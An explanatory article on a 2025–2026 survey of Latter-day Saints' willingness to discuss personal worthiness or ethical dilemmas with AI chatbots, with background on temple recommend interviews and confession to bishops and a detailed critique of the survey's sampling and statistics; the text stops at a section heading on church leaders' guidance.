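# Latter-day Saints and confession to AI: the 2025–2026 survey, what it found and what it means

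## What do worthiness and confession mean to Latter-day Saints?

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, long known as the Mormon church, is a Christian denomination based in Salt Lake City, Utah. Its members believe that Joseph Smith restored the original church of Christ in the nineteenth century. The church's *2025 Statistical Report* (2026) lists 17,887,212 members, 32,046 local congregations and 204 working temples at the end of 2025. The church is led by a president whom members regard as a prophet. Members formally accepted Dallin H. Oaks as the eighteenth president in April 2026, according to Deseret News' *Latter-day Saint membership passed 17.88 million in 2025 as church's growth accelerates* (2026). The president and his counselors form the First Presidency, the highest governing body. The second-highest is the Quorum of the Twelve, whose members are called apostles.

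The church's local leaders are unpaid laymen. A bishop leads each congregation, or ward, and a stake president leads each stake, a group of several wards. They work from the General Handbook, the church's book of policy and instruction, which ordinary members can also read.

A bishop judges whether members are worthy to take part in certain rites, and he hears confessions of serious sin. Both duties are relevant to a survey of US members that researchers at BYU–Idaho and the University of Southern California reported in November 2026. The share who thought it appropriate to discuss their personal worthiness with an AI chatbot rose from 17% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

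### Worthiness and the temple recommend

Worthiness is a member's standing, judged by the church's standards of belief and conduct. Members must be judged worthy to be ordained to the priesthood, serve missions, hold some posts in the congregation and, most importantly, enter the temple. Temples are separate from the meetinghouses used for Sunday services. In temples, couples marry for eternity, members stand in for the dead in baptisms, and adults receive the endowment, a ceremony in which they make covenants (solemn promises) with God.

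To enter a temple, a member needs a temple recommend, which is a card or its mobile equivalent. *26. Temple Recommends* (2026), a chapter of the church's General Handbook, requires adults who have received the endowment to have a private interview with the bishop or one of his two counselors, and then another with a member of the stake presidency. Both leaders sign the recommend. The member also signs it, to affirm that they answered honestly, and must renew it every two years, as the church explains on its *Temple Recommend* page. Young people can apply from January of the year they turn 12. They need only the first interview, and their recommend covers only baptisms for the dead.

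The full interview has sixteen numbered questions, some in several parts. Leaders may adapt them to a member's age and circumstances but may not add or remove a requirement. The first four concern belief in God, in Christ's Atonement, in the Restoration through Joseph Smith, and in the president and apostles as "prophets, seers, and revelators". Most of the others concern conduct. Leaders ask whether the member obeys the law of chastity, which forbids sex outside a marriage between a man and a woman, pays a full tithe, and obeys the Word of Wisdom, the health code that rules out alcohol, tobacco, coffee and tea. They also ask about honesty, keeping the Sabbath, treatment of family and, for adults, money owed to a former spouse or children. The fifteenth question is whether the member has serious sins that still need resolving with priesthood authorities, and the sixteenth is whether the member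 considers himself or herself worthy to enter the temple.

The bishop usually has little to go on except the member's answers, so the member's own judgement comes first. Members decide what counts as a serious sin when they answer question fifteen, and whether they are worthy when they answer question sixteen. The church (2019) published the questions so that members could understand the requirements and prepare. They can go through them beforehand, alone or with any adviser they like.

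Members disagree about what the interview measures. Steve Evans, a Salt Lake City attorney and blogger quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune's *While applauding latest changes, Mormons concede they are no cure-all* (2018), thinks the questions are mostly about community boundaries. He points out that bishops ask about smoking but not whether you love your neighbor. He thinks everyone should answer "no" to the last question, because nobody is worthy and that is the point of Jesus Christ. Rosalynde Welch, a mother of four in St. Louis, told the newspaper she no longer knew how to make spiritual sense of "worthiness" and treated the interviews as a way to reinforce commitment to church, family and community.

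### Confession, to God and to the bishop

Latter-day Saints are supposed to confess all their sins to God in prayer, and usually also to anyone they have wronged. For most sins that is enough. But some, especially sexual ones, must be confessed to the bishop before the Lord will forgive them, according to *Why and What Do I Need to Confess to My Bishop?* (2013), an article in New Era, then the church's magazine for teenagers.

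*Confession*, an entry in the church's Bible study helps, gives the formal rule that a member must go to the bishop when the sin is one for which the church might take away membership or impose some other discipline. *New Era* offered teenagers a much looser test. It told them "Your conscience will tell you" and said that anyone feeling guilty, unsettled or unhappy about a mistake probably needs to talk to the bishop. An anxious sixteen-year-old following that advice could end up in the bishop's office for something that would never get there under the formal rule. Under either test, members must first decide for themselves whether they need to see the bishop.

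The church's *32. Repentance and Church Membership Councils* (2020) gives a bishop several options after a member confesses a serious sin. He can only counsel the person, or he can also impose informal restrictions, such as suspending the right to enter the temple, pray aloud in meetings or take the sacrament (the bread and water of the Sunday service). These restrictions may last from a few weeks to more than a year, and they don't go on the membership record. With the stake president's approval, he can instead convene a membership council, in which he and his counselors meet with the member and may formally restrict privileges or withdraw membership, which the church called excommunication until 2020.

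Whether leaders hold a membership council depends on the sin. Murder, rape, child abuse and incest, among others, always require one. Leaders decide whether to hold one for adultery, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, theft and abortion. Leaders do not normally hold councils for unpaid tithing, masturbation, breaking the Word of Wisdom or most use of pornography. For members who have received the endowment and will probably lose their membership, the council must take place at stake level.

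The church states in *Confession* that a bishop "cannot and does not forgive sin". He may waive the penalty that the church could have imposed, but the member must still obtain forgiveness from God. In Catholic confession, the priest pronounces absolution, and Catholics believe that God forgives the penitent through that act. A Catholic can also choose the priest and may speak from behind a screen. A Latter-day Saint normally confesses face to face to the bishop of his or her own ward, who may well be a neighbor and will conduct later interviews. Members must still confess serious sins to the bishop, which many people would find embarrassing. *New Era* anticipated that worry ("He thinks I am a better person than that") and promised that the bishop would be kind.

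The church also requires the bishop to keep confessions confidential. He may not repeat what he hears, even to his wife, though he may confer with the stake president about a possible council, and he must act if someone's life is in danger. Many legal systems also protect this confidentiality.

### A worked case

Suppose an unmarried woman of thirty has received her endowment and has slept with her boyfriend. She wants to attend her sister's temple wedding next month, but her recommend is about to expire.

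She prays, confesses to God and ends the sexual relationship. If she had lost her temper with her sister, confessing to God and apologizing might have been enough. But sex outside marriage is in the middle group of serious sins, so she also needs to confess to her bishop. She could avoid confessing, answer "yes" when he asks about the law of chastity, and probably still get a recommend. Suppose instead that she tells him the truth.

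He should ask only enough to learn what she did, how often and for how long, how it has affected others, and what her attitude toward it is. The church forbids him to ask out of personal curiosity. Then he weighs the case. She came forward voluntarily, had not done it before, and has stopped, all of which favor counseling. But she has broken covenants she made in the temple, which makes a council more likely. The handbook lists factors to consider but gives no formula for weighing them, and he is to pray about them and consult the stake president.

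Suppose he decides on counseling and suspends her temple attendance. He might also ask her not to take the sacrament for a while, although that should not be the first restriction for someone who is plainly repentant. She meets with him again to report how things are going. The church sets no waiting period for a new recommend. The bishop and stake president decide when enough time has passed to show genuine repentance, and they are supposed to give more weight to good conduct over time than to intense sorrow in a single interview. She will very likely miss the wedding. When the bishop is satisfied, she answers the questions again with him and then with the stake presidency.

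If the relationship had ended ten years ago and she had kept the standards since, confession could complete her repentance rather than begin it. The *New Era* article describes a similar case. During a recommend interview, a middle-aged woman told her bishop about something she had done as a teenager, more than thirty years earlier, and he treated the confession as the last step of her repentance.

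If she had only drunk coffee, nobody would hold a council. But she could not truthfully say that she obeys the Word of Wisdom, and leaders should issue a recommend only to members who answer the questions appropriately. So a person can fall short of worthiness without committing what the church calls a serious sin, and a member who talks about "my worthiness" could be referring to an affair or to drinking coffee.

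### The dispute over one-to-one interviews

The sharpest argument about these interviews has been over teenagers. Bishops and their counselors meet young people individually from about the age of 12, and for years the child was commonly alone in a room with a man, with a parent at most in the hallway. Some leaders kept their questions general, but The Salt Lake Tribune's *Mormon church publicizes revised guidelines for youth interviews* (2018) described others who went far beyond the scripted questions and quizzed teenagers about masturbation or petting. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Mormons post list of questions asked during youth interviews*, adults recalled detailed questions about their sexual activity, or punishment after they admitted masturbating. Such recollections establish that this happened in some wards, but not how often.

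Sam Young, a former bishop from Houston, led the campaign against the practice. McCombs (2018) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mormon youth interviews with bishops under scrutiny*, that Young wanted a parent or other adult at every meeting and no sexual questions beyond whether the child obeyed the law of chastity. On March 30, 2018, about 1,000 people marched to church headquarters with petitions, for which organizers had gathered 55,000 signatures.

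Other critics objected to the interview itself. Jennifer Finlayson-Fife, a Chicago therapist, told the Tribune that the questions were mostly about demonstrating "compliance", and that routine questions about masturbation taught young people to think of themselves as defective. She wanted women to interview girls. Amy Albers Hillis, a mother in Florida, asked why a bishop could not just find out how the children were doing.

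The church had already made a concession that week by allowing a child, youth or woman to invite another adult into the interview, under a rule quoted in Deseret News' *Updated LDS policy allows another adult to sit in on leaders' interviews*. In June the church released new guidelines and, for the first time, the list of questions for young people, in *First Presidency Releases New Guidelines for Interviewing Youth* (2018). Bishops were to share both with parents before the first interview. A commentary published by Religion News Service called this a step forward but doubted that a twelve-year-old should have to know about the right to a companion and ask for one.

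The church kept the interviews. The First Presidency's June guidelines described them as a chance to help young people repent and become disciples of Christ, and described bishops as divinely appointed judges. In *Church Provides Statement Regarding Youth Interviews*, a reply to questions about Young, the church added that children benefit from good relationships with leaders. There is also a practical argument for privacy. James McConkie, another former bishop, told the Tribune that some teenagers "would never have come in if parents were going to be there." Requiring a parent to attend would also not protect a child whom that parent is abusing.

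Young kept campaigning, including with a 23-day hunger strike, and lost his membership that September. The local council cited his "persistent, aggressive effort to persuade others" and denied that it was punishing disagreement, according to Religion & Politics' *Sam Young Announces He Was Excommunicated by Local Church Leaders* (2018).

The church has since changed its rules further in the direction critics wanted. Its *31. Interviews and Other Meetings with Members* (2024) requires a parent or other adult to be present whenever a leader meets a young person, though the young person may ask that adult to wait outside the door. Members of any age may bring someone, and leaders should not probe unnecessarily. Still, only the bishopric and stake presidency can conduct recommend interviews, so women do not interview girls for the temple. Interviews are still ordinarily private conversations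 between two people. The church's October 2026 *Summary of Recent Updates* (2026) lists no changes to the chapters on interviews or repentance.

### Personal revelation

A bishop has no seminary degree and usually no training as a counselor. Members trust his judgement largely because they believe God helps him. *New Era* described him as entitled to revelation from the Holy Ghost about the members of his ward, and the church teaches that he has a gift of discernment. The bishop who heard the thirty-year-old confession sensed the woman's sadness, felt an impression, not based on anything she had said, that she had made a serious mistake in her teens, and asked her about it. The church allows a bishop to arrange an interview because of such an impression, but the impression alone is not sufficient grounds for a membership council.

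Ordinary members expect guidance of the same kind about their own lives, which they call personal revelation. The interviews chapter says it comes in impressions, thoughts and feelings, often during prayer or scripture study. Leaders are supposed to encourage it. When someone brings a problem to the bishop, he should resist giving a solution and instead teach the person to seek God's direction through the scriptures, the words of living prophets and personal revelation.

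Feelings can mislead, and the church does not ask members to rely on them alone. In its December 2020 handbook revision, the church (2020) counseled members to combine the guidance of the Holy Ghost with careful study and to use reliable sources. It named scripture, the living prophets and the General Handbook as the authorities on doctrine and policy. A member who reads widely before praying over a decision is therefore doing what the church recommends. The church added a handbook section on AI in its December 2025 update. Church leaders object to using AI for the part of this process that members believe only the Holy Ghost can supply.

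## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

Matthew Miles, who teaches political science at BYU–Idaho, conducted the study with Peter Cardon, a business communication professor at the University of Southern California, and a third co-author. The researchers wanted to know whether members were listening to church leaders, who had been warning since at least 2024 against relying on AI in matters of faith, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Mormon Land’: Should you confess your sins to A.I.?* (2026), which introduces a podcast interview with Miles and Cardon.

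The figures come from press accounts. Deseret News (2025) covered the first results, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 results. Both newspapers mostly paraphrase the questions, and the exact wording matters for some of them.

### Who answered

The polling firm Centiment surveyed Latter-day Saints in fall 2025 and again in fall 2026. BYU–Idaho students also ran a snowball survey in fall 2025, asking participants to pass the questionnaire on to people they knew. Together, the three surveys produced 1,797 responses from across the United States. Because the snowball survey ran only in 2025, the mix of people surveyed was slightly different in the two years.

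Respondents counted as Latter-day Saints if they said they were. The group could therefore include people who still identified as members but had not been to church in years, while leaving out anyone who remained on the church's rolls but no longer identified with it.

Deseret News described the 2025 data a little differently, reporting that Miles and Cardon had taken the Latter-day Saint answers from a larger survey of Americans. Both descriptions can be accurate if Centiment polled the general public and the researchers kept only the church members' answers.

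Miles and Cardon spoke about the early results at a conference on Latter-day Saint perspectives on AI in the church's office building in Salt Lake City in November 2025. The program on the conference web page, Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence*, lists an invitation-only session on November 4 called "OI Survey: Latter-day Saint Attitudes on AI". Faith Matters, a Latter-day Saint organization, hosted the event with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. "OI" presumably stands for Organized Intelligence, so the organizers may have been involved in the survey, but the title does not establish who designed or paid for it.

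### What changed in a year

The share of members willing to "discuss my personal worthiness" with an AI chatbot rose from 17% to 29%, a relative increase of about 70%, although roughly seven in ten still did not endorse the idea.

Approval of AI as an ethical adviser rose even more. About a quarter of respondents in 2025 thought it appropriate to use AI to "receive advice on personal ethical dilemmas", and 42% did in 2026. That category is much broader than worthiness. It includes questions a member would have no reason to take to the bishop, such as whether to report a colleague's padded expenses.

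It isn't entirely clear whether the two questions asked for the same kind of answer. The Salt Lake Tribune wrote that members found ethical advice "appropriate" but were "willing" to discuss worthiness, and a person can think something is acceptable for others without intending to do it. The quoted phrases would both fit as endings to a single question about appropriate uses of AI, so the difference may well come from the newspaper's paraphrase. In that case, the 29% are people who approve of such conversations, and the number who would have one could be lower.

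Latter-day Saint congregations have no professional preacher, so members take turns giving short sermons, called talks, on Sundays. In 2025, 64% of respondents approved of using AI to write one, and the 2026 figure was only slightly lower.

Meanwhile, members became less worried about AI. Concern about people using it to impersonate others fell by 10 points, concern about bias by 11, and concern about accuracy by 13. In the first results, at least 75% of every group of members that the researchers identified worried about inaccurate information. If the 13-point drop refers to the same question, more than 60% were still worried in 2026. In that case, many members must have accepted AI as a moral adviser while doubting its accuracy.

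The Salt Lake Tribune interpreted these trends to mean that members become less suspicious of AI as they get to know it. That is plausible, but chatbots also improved during the year. Some members may have worried less about accuracy because they ran into fewer mistakes.

The study also asked for members' views on data centers, the large computing sites that AI systems run on.

### Three kinds of member

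Miles and Cardon sorted respondents into three groups. "Silicon Saints" use AI throughout their religious lives and have few qualms about it. "Compartmentalizers" use it often but generally keep it apart from their faith. "Spiritual Skeptics" have deeper concerns and tend to avoid it altogether. The group profiles in the table come from The Salt Lake Tribune and draw on all the data. The table also includes a question about AI coaches from the first results, which Deseret News reported.

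| Group | Share of members | Age | "Very active" in the church | Accept an AI coach for spiritual growth (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Saints | About a third | Younger | Nearly 60% | 69% |
| Compartmentalizers | About 45% | Most evenly spread | 49% | 30% |
| Spiritual Skeptics | About a quarter | Many baby boomers | 40% | 19% |

The Skeptics shrank noticeably between the two Centiment waves, and the Silicon Saints appear to be growing.

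The group keenest on AI has the largest share of very active members. This is surprising because one might expect the most committed members to be the most cautious, given what their leaders have told them. Out of every hundred or so respondents, the table implies about 20 very active Silicon Saints, 22 very active Compartmentalizers and 10 very active Skeptics. Most very active members therefore belong to the other two groups, though Silicon Saints make up a little under 40% of the very active, compared with about a quarter of everyone else.

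The group names also don't fit every member. Three in ten Compartmentalizers, whose name implies that they keep AI out of their faith, would accept an AI coach for spiritual growth, as would almost one in five Skeptics. Nearly a third of Silicon Saints did not endorse the idea.

Even the more reluctant groups were fairly accepting of AI for more ordinary religious tasks. About three-quarters of each group thought it appropriate for family history, the ancestor research behind temple baptisms for the dead. Approval ranged from one-half to 88% for gospel study and from 48% to 80% for preparing a talk or lesson, apparently with the least enthusiastic group at the low end and the most enthusiastic at the high end. If so, about half of the Skeptics approved of using AI to study the gospel. They may avoid AI themselves but still think it acceptable for others.

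Weighting the coach answers by the size of the groups gives an overall approval of about 40%, probably slightly less in 2025, when there were more Skeptics. That allows a rough ranking of what members accepted that year:

- family history, about 75%
- writing a talk, 64%
- a coach for spiritual growth, about 40%
- advice on an ethical dilemma, about 25%
- discussing personal worthiness, 17%

Approval was lower the more a task involved judging a person's conduct rather than looking things up. Worthiness had the lowest approval, which makes its rise to 29% more striking than a similar rise for family history would have been, though it also had much more room to grow.

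### What people ask a church chatbot

These are all opinions about what is acceptable, but another speaker at the conference had some evidence of what people do. Josh Coates, executive director of the B.H. Roberts Foundation, created LDSBot, a chatbot that answers questions about the church from a database of scripture, leaders' sermons, lesson materials and the General Handbook. Deseret News reported that a couple of hundred thousand people had used it for 900,000 conversations.

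Coates classed 78% of the queries as being about doctrine, theology or scripture, 17% as about talks and lessons, and 11% as about church administration and policy. The categories evidently overlap, and none is for worthiness or sin. But some of the questions Coates shared were very personal. One person wanted to serve a mission and asked whether it was enough to hope, rather than know, that God and Jesus Christ are real. That is close to a question about worthiness, because bishops ask about belief.

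Coates thought such people were looking for a safe place to get preliminary answers before they spoke to a church leader. If so, a chatbot conversation could lead to a visit to the bishop rather than replace it. The queries alone are not enough to tell, because they don't show what the person did next. LDSBot's users are also a self-selected group who chose a bot designed to be favorable to the church, and some may not be members.

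### Are members ignoring their leaders?

Miles and Cardon concluded that church leaders are struggling to influence how members use AI, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. The survey's figures on worthiness and ethics support that conclusion. In June 2026, between the two waves, the apostle Gerrit W. Gong released a video urging members not to let AI replace prayer or meaningful conversation. By that fall, more members approved of taking moral questions to a chatbot than in the first wave.

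The figures on talks are harder to interpret. Gong urged members in August 2025 not to write their talks with AI, yet 64% approved of doing so that fall. In December the church put similar guidance in its General Handbook, and over the following year approval of AI-written talks stayed flat while approval of AI advice on ethics and worthiness climbed. The written policy may have prevented an increase, or nearly everyone who was ever going to accept AI-written talks may have already done so by 2025.

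Leaders may also have had some influence even if approval rose, since it might have risen faster without their warnings. The researchers could check this by looking at how much attitudes changed among Americans who never heard the warnings. If the 2026 wave, like the 2025 data, was part of a larger national survey, they may already have the data for this comparison.

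## How much can the survey's figures bear?

### "Discuss" and "confess"

Miles and Cardon asked members about using AI to "discuss my personal worthiness". The word "confess" came from headlines. The Salt Lake Tribune asked in its podcast title whether you should confess your sins to AI, and added that some Latter-day Saints say yes. Two days later, IBTimes UK ran almost the same headline, *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026).

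To confess is to admit to a serious sin, but a member can discuss worthiness without confessing anything. They might ask a chatbot whether herbal tea breaks the Word of Wisdom, or what bishops usually count as a serious sin. Respondents who approved of "discussing" could have had either sort of conversation in mind, and there's no way to tell which.

Even if every respondent had pictured a confession, approving of confession to a chatbot doesn't mean using it in place of the bishop. The thirty-year-old woman who slept with her boyfriend might think it acceptable for members to talk to a chatbot about such things, be willing to do it herself, or even have done it. The chatbot takes the bishop's place only if she then decides that she has dealt with the matter and never confesses to him. Even then, it can't sign her recommend, so she would still have to answer the bishop's question about serious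 sins.

The survey measured approval of confessing to an AI, or possibly willingness to do it. It did not measure how many people have done so, or whether they did so instead of confessing to a person. The share who have confessed to an AI could be well below 29%, since people approve of many things they never do. It could conceivably be higher, because someone in distress can type out a secret to an AI and still think they should have taken it elsewhere.

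### The change from 17% to 29%

Centiment appears to have questioned a different sample of members each fall. Two samples can show that opinion shifted among members as a whole, but not which members shifted. A 12-point rise could mean that 12% of members came round to the idea and nobody turned against it, or that 25% came round and 13% turned against it. The Tribune's reading, that members grow less suspicious as they get to know AI, is about individuals, so testing it properly would require interviewing the same people twice.

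The rise may be due to chance, since any two samples contain different people and will differ a little. The likely size of that difference depends on how many people answered in each wave. We can assume roughly 600, an even split of the 1,797 responses across the three surveys, though the real split may be quite different.

The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary from one pair of samples to another, is then

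√(0.17 × 0.83 / 600 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 600) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 4.7 points. The rise would be 12 points, with a range of about 7 to 17.

That is too optimistic, because it treats every answer as equally informative. Pollsters usually weight their data, counting people from groups that responded less more heavily, which makes the results noisier. The "design effect" measures this loss of precision. A design effect of 2 means that 600 interviews are only as informative as a simple random sample of 300. The margin then grows by a factor of the square root of 2, to about 6.7 points, and the rise lies between roughly 5 and 19 points.

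A design effect of 2 is probably cautious. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 people from an online panel and reports a margin of error of 3.2 points, including the effect of weighting. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.3.

The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the guess of 600. Even with a design effect of 2, the interval would include zero only if each wave had fewer than about 185 people, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Chance could explain the small dip in approval of AI-written talks, however. The margin of error on that comparison is more than 5 points even without a design effect, so approval could have risen or fallen slightly.

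This arithmetic is valid only if the people who answered resemble the members who didn't. If people who take online surveys are more comfortable with technology than other members, both waves will overstate approval. A sample ten times larger would have a smaller margin of error but would overstate approval just as much.

This kind of selection bias could distort the 29% figure more than the 12-point rise. If both waves overstate approval by 5 points, subtracting one from the other removes the error. But that works only if the bias stayed the same, which means the researchers have to recruit people the same way both times.

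### The students' survey

The BYU–Idaho students ran their snowball survey only in 2025. If the researchers combined the students' responses with Centiment's to get the 2025 figures, they compared a mixed sample from 2025 with a Centiment-only sample from 2026.

The Salt Lake Tribune introduced the trends as a comparison of "the entire pool of respondents", which might mean respondents to all three surveys or only that the figures aren't broken down by type of member.

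The effect could go in either direction. Suppose the 2025 figure came from 600 Centiment respondents and 600 people the students recruited. If 22% of the Centiment group and 12% of the students' group approved of discussing worthiness with AI, the combined figure would be 17%, but the rise between the two Centiment waves would be 7 points instead of 12. If the two groups' percentages were reversed, that rise would be 17 points. Students at a church university might be more open to AI because they are young, or warier because they hear more from church leaders, so it's hard to guess which case is closer to the truth.

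Other researchers who survey Latter-day Saints avoid this sort of data. Josh Coates, the creator of LDSBot, and the data scientist Stephen Cranney ran a large survey of members in 2023 and threw out the responses that arrived by word of mouth. They argued in Deseret News that snowball surveys reveal little about members as a whole, however many people respond.

The students' responses could also help explain the study's strangest result, that the members keenest on AI are the most active in the church. Nearly 60% of Silicon Saints called themselves very active, against about 46% of the other two groups combined. People recruited through BYU–Idaho students are likely to be young and devout. If they also use AI a lot, because students do, adding them to the data would make devotion and openness to AI appear linked.

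To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the students recruited 600 people, of whom 75% were very active and half were Silicon Saints. Suppose also that 40% of Centiment's 1,200 respondents were very active and a quarter were Silicon Saints, and that activity was unrelated to openness to AI within each sample. In the combined sample, 57.5% of Silicon Saints would be very active, compared with 49% of everyone else. Combining the samples would by itself produce a gap of almost 9 points, compared with the observed gap of about 14.

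These numbers are invented, though they roughly reproduce the study's overall shares of very active members and Silicon Saints. The link may well be real, but an easy way to check would be to leave out the students' survey and then compare more and less active members of the same age.

A smaller problem is that respondents rated their own activity, and Coates and Cranney note in Deseret News that people tend to embellish how observant they are. The comparison still holds if everyone embellishes about equally, but if Silicon Saints do it more, that explains part of the gap.

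### People who answer surveys for rewards

Companies like Centiment mostly work with opt-in panels, people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. The rewards attract some people, called bogus respondents by pollsters, who click through as many surveys as they can without reading them.

Opt-in surveys can produce startling results. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization, asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who said they were under 30 said yes. In December 2023, another pollster's opt-in survey found that 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses, 3% agreed.

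Pew also says that opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods for some purposes, such as elections. They do worst with rare opinions and with young people. The 17% figure from the worthiness question is low enough to raise the first concern, and Silicon Saints are disproportionately young.

The most recent test is Andrew Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026). Mercer, Pew's principal methodologist, used a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that included four trap questions: whether they had visited the International Space Station, served on a class of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, used Fizzypress (a social media site Pew had made up), or received money in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the space station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

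Many of these people say yes to nearly everything. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that share to 1%.

If 7% of the Latter-day Saint sample would also approve of anything, then about 11% of genuine respondents approved of discussing worthiness with AI in 2025 and about 24% did in 2026. Both figures are lower than the reported ones, but the rise between them is, if anything, slightly larger.

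More worryingly, the number of bogus respondents may have grown between the waves. If there were none in 2025, and a seventh of the 2026 sample approved of everything, approval of worthiness conversations would have climbed from 17% to 29% without any real member changing their mind. But approval of AI-written talks would also have risen, from 64% to about 69%, and it fell slightly. People who say yes to everything should also have said they were worried about accuracy, bias and impersonation, but each of those worries declined by at least 10 points. The overall pattern therefore doesn't look much like an increase in careless yeses. This isn't conclusive, since bogus respondents don't always answer so simply. In Mercer's data they disproportionately claimed to have voted for Donald Trump, whichever candidate appeared first.

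Bogus respondents could also have distorted the types. Mercer found that they disproportionately claim to be young, perhaps because researchers are looking for young people. A careless respondent who claims to be 22, ticks "very active" and approves of every use of AI would look like a Silicon Saint.

False claims of membership are a particular problem in surveys of small religious groups, because even a low rate of them can produce a large share of the apparent members. If a survey of 100,000 Americans includes 900 real Latter-day Saints, and one in 200 of the other respondents falsely claims to be one, about 500 of the roughly 1,400 apparent members will be false, more than a third. This could affect the survey's first results, which, according to Deseret News (2025), came from Latter-day Saints within a larger sample of Americans. Advertising a survey as being for members only might not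 help, since people who want the reward would then know what to claim.

### Answers written by AI

Some survey responses now come from AI. When Mercer's survey asked people what they would like politicians in Washington to know about their situation, about 1% of the answers looked machine-written. These were easy to catch because they had a stiff, formal style or used phrases such as "As an AI". Mercer cautions that subtler ones may have gone undetected.

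That survey took place a year before the first wave of the Latter-day Saint study and two years before the second, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on the future of polling warned that bad actors were using AI to fake survey responses at scale. Religious surveys are vulnerable too. Meneses, in *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, describes the withdrawal of a widely publicized 2024 survey that had appeared to show rising church attendance in Britain, and treats it as a warning about bogus respondents and AI-assisted fraud.

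AI-generated answers to the worthiness question would be especially hard to detect, because a ticked box has no writing style. It's also unclear how such answers would affect the results. A program answering as a devout Latter-day Saint might repeat the church's warnings or approve of AI. Real members who have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire to save time are presumably among the keener AI users, so the answers it gives for them may still be roughly right.

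### Other ways to find Latter-day Saints

The main reason to use an opt-in panel is that few Americans are Latter-day Saints. An appendix published by BYU Studies, *Latter-day Saint Spiritual Seismology and Family Foundations of Youth Development Methods Survey*, describes a 2025 opt-in survey of 100,741 American adults that included 1,668 current and former members, 53% of them current. At that rate, a pollster would have to interview nearly 70,000 randomly selected Americans to find 600 current members.

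The same appendix describes a more careful approach. In 2016, the Family Foundations of Youth Development project picked 10,000 Utah households at random from a commercial database to find families with a child aged 12 to 14. Just over 60% of the eligible households took part. The researchers have gone back to the participants every two years, and more than 70% of those who took part in 2022 did so again in 2024. A study like this can show individuals changing their minds, but it takes years, and this one covers only young people and their parents in Utah, Arizona and Southern California.

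Coates and Cranney's survey falls somewhere in between. They sent nearly 80,000 postcards to households in counties where at least 15% of residents were Latter-day Saints, inviting current and former members to an online questionnaire (B.H. Roberts Foundation, *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey*, 2024). They also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, and received 3,865 valid responses in total.

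Postcards keep out most people who take surveys for a living, because the foundation chooses the addresses. But they brought in only about one usable response for every sixty sent, and the counties they went to contain just 37% of American members. The people who replied were also older and better educated than members in general. According to the B.H. Roberts Foundation's methodology report, only 8% of the current members who responded to postcards were under 30. Weighting raised this to 23%, so each of the roughly 70 young respondents counted about three times. That would be a serious weakness for a question about AI, because age matters so much. Centiment's panel probably reaches young members more easily, though it also attracts more people pretending to be young.

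The foundation also tested whether recruitment method affected the answers. Members recruited through Facebook differed from postcard respondents on 16 of 21 questions, usually giving more liberal answers, even after Coates and Cranney accounted for age, education, church attendance and other characteristics. Most of the differences were small, but weighting by age and education still might not make the students' survey comparable with Centiment's.

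The church has the best list of members, and in 1967 it gave the sociologist Armand Mauss access to its rolls for a survey of 958 members in Salt Lake City and San Francisco. A random sample from the rolls would avoid impostors and professional survey-takers, and would include people who no longer think of themselves as members. But members might not answer questions about worthiness frankly in a survey that used the church's own list.

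### Sorting members into types

The three types of member depend on further decisions. Researchers often sort respondents using cluster analysis, and Coates and Cranney used a common version, k-means, on their 2023 data. Miles and Cardon may have used something else, but k-means illustrates the choices involved.

The researcher picks which survey questions to include and converts the answers to numbers, so that each respondent becomes a point in space and people with similar answers sit close together. The researcher then chooses how many groups to look for. A computer places that many center points and assigns each respondent to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its group and reassigns everyone, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing.

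The computer will always return the number of groups requested, whether or not people naturally fall into them. Even if a population's attitudes vary smoothly from enthusiasm to distrust, requesting three groups will produce enthusiasts, skeptics and a large middle. Statistical tests can help in choosing the number, but they often leave room for judgement.

Coates and Cranney divided members into two groups: "All-in Adherents", about 81% of members, and "Selective Adherents", the other 19%, who were less certain in their beliefs and less observant. The data scientist Alex Bass produced another typology from Pew's surveys of nearly 2,000 members, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Active Latter-day Saints increasingly abandoning orthodox views* (2025). These schemes are compatible because they sort people by different questions. A Silicon Saint, for example, could be all-in or selective.

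The boundaries between the groups are as much a matter of choice as the number of groups. Suppose respondents judged ten religious uses of AI, and equal numbers approved of none, one, two and so on up to ten. If a Silicon Saint is someone who approves of at least eight uses, Silicon Saints make up 27% of members, but if the threshold is seven, they make up 36%.

Researchers should also avoid treating the answers used to form the groups as findings about those groups. If Miles and Cardon used the question about AI coaches to sort respondents, we would expect Silicon Saints to like AI coaches. Differences in age and church activity are more informative if they did not use those questions to sort respondents too.

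Miles and Cardon had already named the same three types when they presented their 2025 data, before the second wave. The types' reappearance in the combined responses is some evidence that they are more than an accident of one sample, but only if Miles and Cardon sorted those responses from scratch instead of carrying over the old scheme. How far the reported growth of the Silicon Saints can be trusted depends on whether the survey used the same questions and the same boundaries between types in both years, and on whether the 2025 count included the students' recruits.

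## What have church leaders said about AI and spiritual guidance?

Most of the guidance on AI comes from two apostles, David A. Bednar and Gerrit W. Gong, and from a section that the church added to its General Handbook in December 2025. Leaders object to letting AI take the place of God, personal effort or other people, but they approve of many other uses.

### The guidance from 2024 to 2026

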